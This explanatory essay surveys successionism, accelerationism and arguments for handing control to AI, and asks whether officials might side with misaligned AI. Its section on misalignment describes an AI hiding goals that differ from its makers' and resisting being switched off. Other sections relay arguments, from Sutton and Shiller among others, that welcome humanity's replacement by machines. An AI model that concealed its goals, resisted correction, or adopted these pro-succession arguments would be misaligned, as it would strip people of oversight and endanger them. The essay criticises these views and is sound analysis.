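# Successionism and accelerationism among policymakers, and the risk that human authorities side with misaligned AI

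## What successionism, accelerationism and handover mean

Successionism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) should replace humanity as the leading form of life, or that this would be acceptable, even if humans die out. Accelerationism is the view that companies and governments should develop AI as fast as possible, with few or no restraints. Most accelerationists expect humans to benefit. A handover is a deliberate transfer of final decision-making power from people to AI, in which humans survive. Critics call support for it "handoverism".

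These were once topics for science fiction and philosophy seminars. They became practical questions because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, and then AI that far surpasses them, usually called superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence soon have had to ask who, or what, should be in charge once it exists.

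### How the three views come apart

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave successionism its name. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres 2026) quotes a definition by Sigal Samuel of Vox, who describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to keep the machines down, or even to align them with human values. One of the view's most active advocates is Daniel Faggella, who calls for a "worthy successor" to humanity. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro 2026) summarizes his position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then make way for it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) reports a milder version, overheard in San Francisco, from people who would find it acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Other successionists rely more on inevitability than on ethics. *The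 Memetics of AI Successionism* describes successionist ideologies as presenting replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. The moral arguments are older than today's AI companies, and some date from the 1980s.

Accelerationism does not depend on any of this. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as believing that AI will be the most beneficial invention in human history, and that people who push for delay have on their hands the blood of the hungry and sick people it could have helped. His argument is entirely about human welfare. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that Guillaume Verdon and others began in 2022, gives accelerationism a theory drawn from physics and markets. Some e/acc writing places much less importance on the human species than Andreessen's argument does.

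The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished successionism from handover in October 2026. In Parekh's (2026) account of the distinction in *AI*, successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it tramples human interests. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, and think that aligned AIs (ones that reliably want what people want them to want) might serve those interests best from positions of control. Alexander finds the case for handover plausible.

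Suppose a company has trained a system that outperforms every human expert, but its engineers don't know what it would do with real power. An accelerationist of Andreessen's kind would lean towards releasing it, believing that delay would lead to deaths. A successionist of Faggella's kind might well hold it back and wait for a better one, because the successor must be "worthy" and this system may not be. A supporter of handover would also hold it back, for the sake of the people who would have to live under it. Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction only after people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that.

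In practice, these positions can overlap. A successionist who wants AI to replace humans soon is also an accelerationist. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest post for the research group Forethought, wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. An AI free to revise its values could in principle conclude that the future should not include humans, so this kind of handover is closer to successionism than Alexander's definition suggests.

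Handover can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary delegation. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a programmer who no longer chooses file structures and accepts whatever Anthropic's model Claude suggests unless it is obviously insane. It also cites a scene from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, in which an army of superintelligences formally answers to a human oversight committee in July 2028 but makes nearly all the important decisions itself. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, points out that anyone running a coding assistant has already given an AI some decision-making power. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separates the question of whether machines should govern people from whether people should let them do more work and make more decisions independently. The word "final" in the definition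 of handover marks this difference. The programmer can take the decisions back at any time, while the committee has the formal right to do so but would have to overrule a system that understands the situation far better than its members do.

Some confusion about handoverism comes from failing to separate people who expect a handover from people who want one. Parekh describes handoverism as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand over control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, limits it to the idea that humanity should. Many people fit the first definition but not the second. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. It would be a mistake to count him as an advocate of handover, although he may not resist it much either.

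### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or the public want, in ways that matter once it has power. *tales of takeover in ccf world* uses the usual analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but it produced people who mostly want sex and don't especially want as many children as possible. For most of prehistory nobody could have told the difference, because sex led to children. Once contraception was available, people who could easily have raised large families chose small ones.

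An AI's makers are in a similar position. They adjust the system repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and whatever goals it ends up with are a by-product. A system with the goals its makers intended and a system with slightly different goals may pass all the same tests. They would behave differently only in conditions that the tests left out, such as holding real power.

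According to Huxiu's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), a Chinese essay on human disempowerment, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that AI is grown more than designed, that the results of large-scale training surprise even the people who run it, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for long.

A capable system might also hide the mismatch if it predicted that its makers would correct it. Brennan explains that owners can turn off a malfunctioning ordinary program until they find the bug, but a misaligned AI might try to stop them from turning it off.

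Estimates of how likely any of this is differ widely and rest on judgement rather than measurement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies. The institute argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and it expects human extinction as the result. According to Huxiu, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent.

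### Who can stop an AI project

An authority is a person or body that can allow, stop or shield an AI project. Several exist today, and they have quite different powers.

- **Company heads** have the most direct control. A chief executive can end a training run or keep a finished model inside the company, usually without asking anyone outside. Axios reported in November 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that some employees consider certain models now in development too powerful ever to release. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but OpenAI's directors learned the limits of that power in November 2023, when they removed Sam Altman and he was back within a week.
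- **Regulators** depend on what the law gives them. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, much of the argument in late 2026 was about powers that Congress might create. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a five-part plan for AI legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, discusses. Its title, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, contains the year's word for such proposals: pacing means slowing or staging the development of the most advanced AI without stopping it altogether.
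- **Courts** can order a company to stop, though only after somebody sues, and judges have to work with existing law.
- **Heads of government** can direct agencies, restrict exports of the chips that AI needs, invoke emergency powers or simply call the executives in. President Donald Trump met AI company heads at the White House on September 29, 2026, at a time when, as Castro notes, some people were calling for a slowdown.
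- **Military commanders** may be the people nearest the switch where an AI runs on defence networks.

None of these brakes works automatically. Someone has to notice the danger, believe it is real and be willing to act, possibly against the interests of a company or country profiting from the system. The loyalties of perhaps a few hundred people therefore matter a great deal.

Siding with an AI means using authority to protect or empower a misaligned AI, or failing to use that authority against one. Officials might do this out of conviction, interest or passivity, or because they have been deceived, and they need not know that the AI is misaligned. Capture occurs when a rule or institution is made to serve those it was meant to restrain, or a faction that has taken it over.

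The central worry is that a misaligned AI would not have to defeat human institutions if enough of the people running them sided with it. They might see it as humanity's successor, or they might trust its advice and like the growth it brought. The laws and agencies meant to contain dangerous AI could then protect it instead.

### Torres's objection to the word "successionism"

Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argues in the October 2026 post that the term "AI successionism" does harm because it describes one route to the end of the human species and obscures another. Successionists want autonomous superintelligences, built from scratch, that would displace people the way an invasive species takes over an island. Many others in Silicon Valley want posthumans who are "extensions of us", meaning people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Members of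 this second group often object strongly to AI succession, but Torres thinks most of them still favour human extinction.

Torres argues that the arrival of posthumans would lead to human extinction. Some people hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, in which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans. Torres considers this hopeless. Biological humans would not last long, on Torres's account, because they would be economically and politically useless to their successors and would use resources that posthumans could put to their own purposes.

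Torres's examples include Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and Amodei, who has written that digital minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out. Human extinction is Torres's own forecast of where such hopes lead, and Torres quotes neither man calling for it.

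Public remarks can be hard to sort even with better labels. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) discusses a post from that same month in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then has no further role. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, but someone who expects machines to be in charge while humans continue in some lesser role could also have written the sentence.

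Torres's objection is based on a wider grouping of seven overlapping beliefs and communities, for which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL. The seven are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern enhanced humans, posthuman minds, the settlement of space and the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Rationalism is a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

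Brennan, writing before the October post, replied that this grouping puts opponents together. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks nobody knows how to build a general AI that would not wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks delaying AI will kill people. Brennan grants that the two men share premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars, and compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan faults Torres for writing as though anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds the rest.

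Brennan's reply weakens the case for the acronym more than it weakens the point about the word. A person can reject successionism and still hope for a posthuman future, and a survey with questions only about AI successors would not identify that person. But the two hopes can have opposite effects on whether someone sides with a misaligned AI. Someone who wants to upload his mind and live among superintelligences needs them to be aligned, as Torres also observes, and so has a strong selfish reason to shut down a misaligned one.

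## The 1980s to 2023: arguments that machines should succeed humanity

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast a "postbiological" world in which machines have pushed the human race aside and carry on its culture without it. Over the next 35 years, other writers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Some thought succession was inevitable, some thought artificial lives could be better than ours, and some calculated that a world of digital minds would contain far more happiness. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and most of them give no reason to help a misaligned AI.

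### Kinship: Moravec's "mind children"

Moravec observed that people inherit both genes, which build the body, and culture, which supplies much of the rest. People now store more and more of their culture outside themselves, above all in computers, and culture changes much faster than genes do. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wrote that technical society was rediscovering in years what biological evolution had taken millions of years to find.

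So far, culture has needed living people to keep it going. Moravec expected machines to take over that work gradually, until they could maintain, copy and improve themselves without human help. He called this a "genetic takeover". Each generation of machines would then pass culture on to the next, and human DNA would no longer be needed.

The argument so far is only a forecast, but Moravec makes it a moral one by calling the machines our "artificial progeny". He cared more about minds than genes, and lamented how much of a person's mental life dies with the body. On that view, machines that inherit our knowledge and ways of thinking are our children in the sense that matters, and most parents hope their children will outdo them.

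Moravec also estimated when machines would match the human brain. The retina sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second, and he reckoned that a computer would need at least a hundred instructions to produce each one, or at least a billion instructions per second. He multiplied this by 10,000 for the whole brain and expected personal computers to reach the resulting ten trillion instructions per second in about forty years. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) predicted that robots that reason like people would arrive between 2030 and 2040. He wrote that humanity might then have produced a "worthy successor", the phrase Faggella uses today.

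Moravec's 1994 paper describes a peaceful future in which robot companies do the work and human voters tax them to pay everyone a pension. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". He saw no reason to give robots the vote, and had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Engineers could also build corporate law into the robots' characters, and law-abiding companies would band together against any that went rogue. Moravec therefore expected people to stay in charge for some time, by methods that would now be called alignment.

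In *After Life* he admitted that it would be disappointing to watch our artificial progeny explore the universe while we stared at them stupidly, and he hoped that people could move their own minds into machines. He therefore belongs to both groups that Torres wants to separate: people who build autonomous successors and people who hope to become posthuman.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. A milder objection is that kinship is a metaphor people can accept or reject. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta whose views are close to Moravec's, more or less conceded this in 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people could see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or see them as alien and be horrified, and that this felt to him like a choice. But if people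 choose whether to feel kinship with AIs, kinship can't determine that choice.

Patel replied that even real kinship with AI wouldn't be enough to justify handing it power. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. He thought parents should give their children sound values without planning their whole lives, and that people might treat AI the same way. Moravec's metaphor of AI as humanity's child largely leaves out the case where developers try to teach an AI one set of values and discover too late that it has learned another.

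### Inevitability: Sutton on AI succession

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In July 2023 he gave a keynote in Shanghai called "AI Succession". Torres, in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, quotes him as calling succession inevitable, allowing that the machines might "displace us from existence", and urging people not to resist. He laid out the reasoning for Patel in four steps:

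1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AIs or AI-augmented people will succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but wanted to know what kind of succession it would be. He compared Sutton to someone in tsarist Russia who says that things are going badly and the country needs change, and said he would want to know which change before supporting it.

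The main weakness of the argument is that, even if Sutton is right that some successor will come, the four steps don't show that people should welcome the first one or leave a particular machine running on a particular day. Doctors know that every patient will die eventually, but they still think it matters when and how.

Step one is also weaker than it looks, because it describes how the world is governed now. An agreement among the few governments whose companies can build superintelligence would make it untrue, at least for a while. Officials who already believed succession was inevitable would have less reason to negotiate such an agreement, so their belief could help bring succession about.

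Sutton does give reasons to welcome succession, separate from the four steps. He divides the history of the universe into stages, from dust and stars through planets and life to designed minds. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds could understand and redesign themselves, and he thinks people should be proud of starting that stage. (Guillaume Verdon's physics-based case for e/acc has a similar cosmic scale.) He also thinks the state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change, and he warns against feeling entitled because humans were here first.

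Sutton's most quoted remark is harsher. He imagines AIs that refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone, and then asks whether it's so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reproduce the remark in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

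Torres's work on the ethics of extinction shows what is wrong with that question. In a 2025 article on extinction by a misaligned superintelligence, Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. (Vilaça's 2026 paper *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* is a reply to that article.) Philosophers disagree about the condition. Some think it adds nothing to whatever was bad about the process. Others think it is a further, perhaps much greater, loss because it rules out all future people, art and science. A few think the world would be better without us. Nearly all of them, including most in the last group, agree that killing everyone alive would be terrible. Sutton's example, a massacre, is about the process, but his question is about the condition. Someone can answer "no, it isn't so bad" and still want to prevent the massacre.

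Sutton's political advice matters more for anyone in office. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument at a University of Toronto event that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes a later talk in which he urged people to embrace AI with courage and pride. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, again opposed centralized control and called for decentralized cooperation. Yet he told Patel that change should be voluntary. A takeover by a misaligned AI would not be voluntary, and he doesn't explain who could prevent one if people had given up central control.

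### Greater worth: Shiller's case for artificial replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller published a more careful argument, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. He asks what people ought to do if they get the choice, without claiming that anything is inevitable. His argument has four premises.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love, creativity and a capacity for happiness.
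2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out what makes human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. Where we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if our choice changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.

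He concludes that once such creatures are possible we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to them.

The third premise needs the most defence. Many people already accept that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. A well-known puzzle is that a different energy policy would lead different couples to meet and different children to be born. The people living in the hotter world would owe their existence to the policy that heated it, so they can't complain that it made them worse off than they would have been. Shiller argues that if the policy is still wrong, it must be because we chose a future with less wellbeing over one with more. It is hard to see why that reasoning would count against making the future worse but not in favour of making it better.

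Extinction, as he describes it, could happen gradually. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial progeny for company. He rules out force and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. People who wanted natural children could still have them, and he leaves open whether refusing to take part would be wrong. He also allows for keeping a token number of humans in small communities for diversity.

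Shiller answers three objections. If hardship gives life some of its value, designers could include the right amount, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had already produced that amount. If medicine could perfect human beings, they would still need farmland and space that digital creatures might not. And if diversity matters, artificial creatures could vary much more than people do. These replies are good if the first two premises hold, because a designer who can choose every trait can address almost any complaint about the result.

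The argument is most vulnerable in its first two premises, since the successor we actually get may lack the qualities that justified making way for it. Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) compares two futures. In one, robots with recognizable hopes settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we can't understand and remember us fondly. In the other, a machine with no inner experience turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between. Consciousness may come with any intelligence powerful enough to outcompete us, or only with a few ways of processing information. An AI society might not contain separate individuals. Music seems to be a by-product of how human brains work, and a machine optimized for a single goal might have none.

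Yudkowsky and Soares go further, saying that they would like to see new minds surpass humanity someday and that they care about minds that run on transistors. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry probably wouldn't care about such things itself. Soares illustrates this in If Anyone Builds It with a parable about an AI that kills everyone and then fills galaxies with elaborate, endlessly varied puppet shows, which satisfy drives it picked up in training and which no conscious being watches. The parable is a reply to the assumption that a very intelligent successor would also be a worthwhile one, whether or not one shares their pessimism about the odds.

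Definitions of humanity can hide the difference. Torres pointed out in a 2025 article that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, a superintelligence that killed every member of our species would itself count as humanity, so human extinction would not have occurred. Other philosophers count a descendant as humanity only if its moral status is at least comparable to ours, which would exclude the puppeteer if it felt nothing. An official who promises to prevent human extinction could be using either of these definitions, or the ordinary one in which humanity means our species.

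Shiller's argument does not support a misaligned AI, which by definition lacks the goals its makers chose for it. But people could mistake such an AI for the successor he describes. He finds it "very reasonable" to hold that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind, and an AI that wanted protection would have good reason to appear conscious, kind and wise. He also says that readers may take the paper as a *reductio*, an argument showing that one of its assumptions must be false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion.

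### Total wellbeing: Shulman and Bostrom's calculation

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ask how much wellbeing a given stock of resources could produce. They do not recommend replacing humanity, and they spend much of the paper looking for a way to avoid it.

Shulman and Bostrom's central idea is the super-beneficiary, a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a creature in 1974, calling it a "utility monster", in a thought experiment against utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build one, and they list nine ways in which a digital mind could qualify.

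Some of the arguments are economic. Software can be copied in moments, while a human baby takes nine months, and a digital mind doesn't need a house, a car or protection from the weather. Others concern pleasure. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters that much, so evolution would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A designer of digital minds could remove that imbalance. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than we do and fit many years of experience into one, though running them faster would take more hardware.

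They offer one illustration that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy then buys either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. Suppose further that a month is worth the same to either kind of mind, and count it as one unit of wellbeing. A world with enough energy for 10,000 human months has these options:

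| Who gets the energy | Human wellbeing | Digital wellbeing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All to humans | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| All to digital minds | 0 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.01% to humans, 99.99% to digital minds | 1 | 1,199,880 | 1,199,881 |

A strict utilitarian picks the second row. If *x* is the fraction that humans receive, the total is 10,000 × (120 − 119*x*), which is highest when *x* is zero. The best value of *x* would still be zero if digital minds were only one percent more efficient than people, because the total would then be 10,000 × (1.01 − 0.01*x*).

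Utilitarians don't usually reach such lopsided results, because a second loaf of bread does a person less good than the first, which favours sharing. Copying digital minds removes this obstacle, because once one mind has enough energy, the next unit can run another that has none. Shulman and Bostrom accept that, under the simplest version of utilitarianism, once super-beneficiaries exist we ought to transfer everything to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

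The third row is the compromise Shulman and Bostrom propose. By the utilitarian's own measure, it achieves slightly more than 99.99 percent of the maximum. They suggest it could also be more than 90 percent as desirable to people as keeping everything, because they expect digital minds to make the world enormously richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times what humanity has today. With ten-thousandfold growth, however, people would have only what they have now, and with thousandfold growth they would have a tenth of it. The 90 percent figure is a judgement that also relies on people having little use for wealth beyond some point.

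The split also looks good to anyone who doesn't know which side will win. A coin toss between the first two rows would give a utilitarian about 50 percent of the maximum in expectation and people an even chance of losing everything, so both should prefer the third row.

Keeping the bargain would be harder than making it. Once the digital minds exist, moving the last unit of energy away from humans would still raise the total by 119, so a strict utilitarian in office would have a reason to do it. Ordinary democratic principles could have the same effect. If a government paid eight billion people a basic income of $10,000 each, then extended it to 792 billion digital minds without raising the budget, everyone would get $100, which might keep a program running but wouldn't feed a person. If the digital minds could also vote, they would outnumber human voters 99 to 1.

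Shulman and Bostrom consider several protections. Societies might limit copying, as they surely would limit births if people could produce a baby every few minutes. Someone who makes many copies that can vote might have to share a single vote with them. Designers might also make a large majority of digital minds want to uphold human rights. Shulman and Bostrom compare the share kept for humans to the costly protection that societies already give to the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But they are uneasy about engineering a mind's preferences so that it consents to the arrangement. The plan would also require designers to give digital minds the values they intend, which they have failed to do if those minds are misaligned.

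Some philosophers would reject the calculation at an earlier step because they think, as Jan Narveson put it, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On that view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. A problem with the strict version is that it also gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version, which gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, avoids this problem and still makes it hard to justify sacrificing everyone alive.

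*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* also objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one being with an enormous claim from a crowd of beings with ordinary claims. The distinction makes no difference to someone who only adds up wellbeing, but it would matter a good deal to a court or a parliament, because a crowd would bring far more votes and individual rights than a single being.

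### The quarrel between Page and Musk over "speciesism"

People who object that humans should come first may be called "speciesist". The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against animals, by analogy with racism, and philosophers such as Peter Singer later popularised it. Shiller makes a version of the charge when he compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race.

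The most famous use of the word "specieist" is in an argument between Larry Page, co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. The *New York Times*, as quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, reported that Page expected people to merge with machines eventually and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best one winning. When Musk said that the machines would then destroy humanity, Page grew frustrated and called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. *Business Insider*, as quoted by Alexander, placed the exchange at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015 and reported his answer as "Well, yes, I am pro-human". Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013.

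Musk has told the story several times, including to Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023, and has called the insult "the last straw". He is also a business rival of Page's, with an interest in how the story sounds. Truthdig attributes to Page the belief that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but that wording is a paraphrase by the physicist Max Tegmark, who had heard Page argue the point. None of these accounts rests on anything Page published. They are consistent enough to show that Page used the insult, but less consistent about what he thought should happen to people.

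Page was Google's chief executive when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. According to Isaacson, Musk tried to talk DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, out of the sale, saying that Page should not control the future of AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* essay, groups Page with Sutton among industry figures who are untroubled that AIs might push humanity aside. According to the essay, their outlook includes a distaste for the human body and a version of "might makes right".

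*Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it*, a 2023 column in spiked, thanked Musk for celebrating the specialness of humankind. Philosophers have defended speciesism more carefully. Shulman and Bostrom note that states routinely do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners with an equal claim, and that a species might likewise be entitled to look after its own. They also warn that people once used similar reasoning to defend the oppression of other human groups.

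In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander offers a different test, in which an alien fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take the planet. The aliens are conscious, individual and more advanced than we are, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. Few people would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander bases his argument on rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would violate however impressive they were. This is a stronger reply than an appeal to species loyalty alone, because someone who rejects every kind of partiality can accept it. It doesn't cover a peaceful replacement of the kind Shiller describes, and Alexander says he'd be most willing to accept a successor that didn't use force.

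Partiality has a further weakness as a defence of humans. People often justify it by saying that we owe more to those who live and work with us than to strangers. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this principle wouldn't exclude digital minds that had become administrators, advisers or personal assistants. A minister who has consulted the same AI every day for years may feel closer to it than to people on the other side of the world.

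### De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, thought disagreements of this kind would end in war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that the dominant political question of the century would be whether to build "artilects", his name for godlike machines vastly more capable than people. Those who wanted to build them, whom he called Cosmists, would regard the work as humanity's destiny, almost as a religion, and would accept some risk that the artilects would exterminate us. Their opponents, the Terrans, would find any such risk unacceptable and would be ready to kill the Cosmists to stop them. A third group would try to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains, and de Garis expected the Terrans to treat them as part of the same threat.

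He predicted billions of deaths late in the century by extrapolating from the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon's time. This method is weak because a trend in past wars can't show that this dispute will start one. He considered himself a Cosmist but dreaded what the Cosmists might bring about.

De Garis expected the Cosmists to have money and power behind them as well as believers, because artificial brains would become an enormous industry and governments and armed forces would not want to fall behind their rivals. This was an early prediction that influential people would favour the machines knowingly, rather than because an AI had tricked them.

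The reported quarrel between Page and Musk only partly fits de Garis's division between Cosmists and Terrans. Page sounds like a Cosmist, but Musk is hardly a Terran, because Terrans want no successor. Torres points out in Truthdig that Musk founded Neuralink to connect human brains with AI, and argues that Musk worries less about whether something will replace us than about what it will be. In de Garis's account, the Terrans also have to strike before the artilects exist, because afterwards it will be too late to stop them.

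## 2022 to 2024: effective accelerationism and its backers

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter account named Beff Jezos announced the launch of e/acc. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran Extropic, a start-up designing computer hardware for AI. De Garis would have considered him a Cosmist, though Verdon doesn't expect a war. By then several well-known Silicon Valley figures had adopted the label, and at least one of them, Marc Andreessen, had goals rather different from those in the founders' writing.

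### Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin

Accelerationism is older than e/acc. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the British philosopher Nick Land traces the idea to the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wondered in 1972 whether revolutionaries should push the market further instead of withdrawing from it. The critic Benjamin Noys named it about four decades later. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version that would keep the technology without capitalism. Land thinks this was hopeless because he counts anything that reliably speeds up society as capital.

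Land contrasts capitalism with a thermostat, which corrects every drift in temperature and so keeps a room much the same. In capitalism, he argues, trade and industry stimulate each other and nothing restrains their growth. The process "grows in order to grow", and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". Land also argues that acceleration uses up the time people have to decide, so a public debate about it will start just too late to matter. He doesn't claim that any of this is good for people, and he calls the process nihilistic.

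Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, contributed less to e/acc than people sometimes suppose. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes him as believing that liberal democracy is turning into an all-powerful bureaucratic oligarchy and that the cure is monarchy. Some technologists turned to Yarvin and Land after the public soured on their industry in the late 2010s. Asparouhova treats these technologists as a separate faction from e/acc's founders. The movement's main founding text credits Land but doesn't mention Yarvin.

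That text praises "network states", communities with their own systems of government that would compete for members, which resemble the small competing states Yarvin had proposed. But Verdon distrusts anyone who holds power permanently. In a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said that a king who never died would be a problem because the system would stop adapting. Land's influence is clearer, although Ali Breland notes in *Mother Jones* that e/acc's proponents keep their distance from him and his far-right views.

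### The argument from physics

Verdon and a co-founder who uses the name bayeslord wrote the movement's fullest early statement. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on July 10, after an earlier post by another anonymous writer, Swarthy. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When energy flows into matter from outside, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of the energy and release it as heat. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
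2. Living things are forms of this kind. A person gives off far more heat than a rock of similar mass, and two people give off more than one, so physics favours life that copies itself.
3. Intelligence lets living things find new sources of energy much faster than evolution alone could.
4. Companies, states and markets do the same on a larger scale. Capitalism keeps moving resources to whoever can use them, which makes it a form of intelligence too.
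5. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilizations. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help the process along.

Jezos and bayeslord derive the first step from work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. For a small system in contact with surroundings at temperature *T*, a central result is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(*Q*/*kT*)

where *Q* is the heat that the system releases along a particular path and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the path is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as to run exactly backwards. Processes that release a lot of heat are therefore very hard to undo.

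However, the equation compares a process with its own reverse, while the e/acc argument depends on a comparison between rival processes. Which of two possible changes happens first also depends on how quickly each can start. A stack of firewood would release a great deal of heat if it burned, yet it can sit in a shed for years. So it doesn't follow that matter always ends up in whatever form releases the most heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay examining the idea, points out that e/acc stretches it from life to "super-organisms" such as countries and markets.

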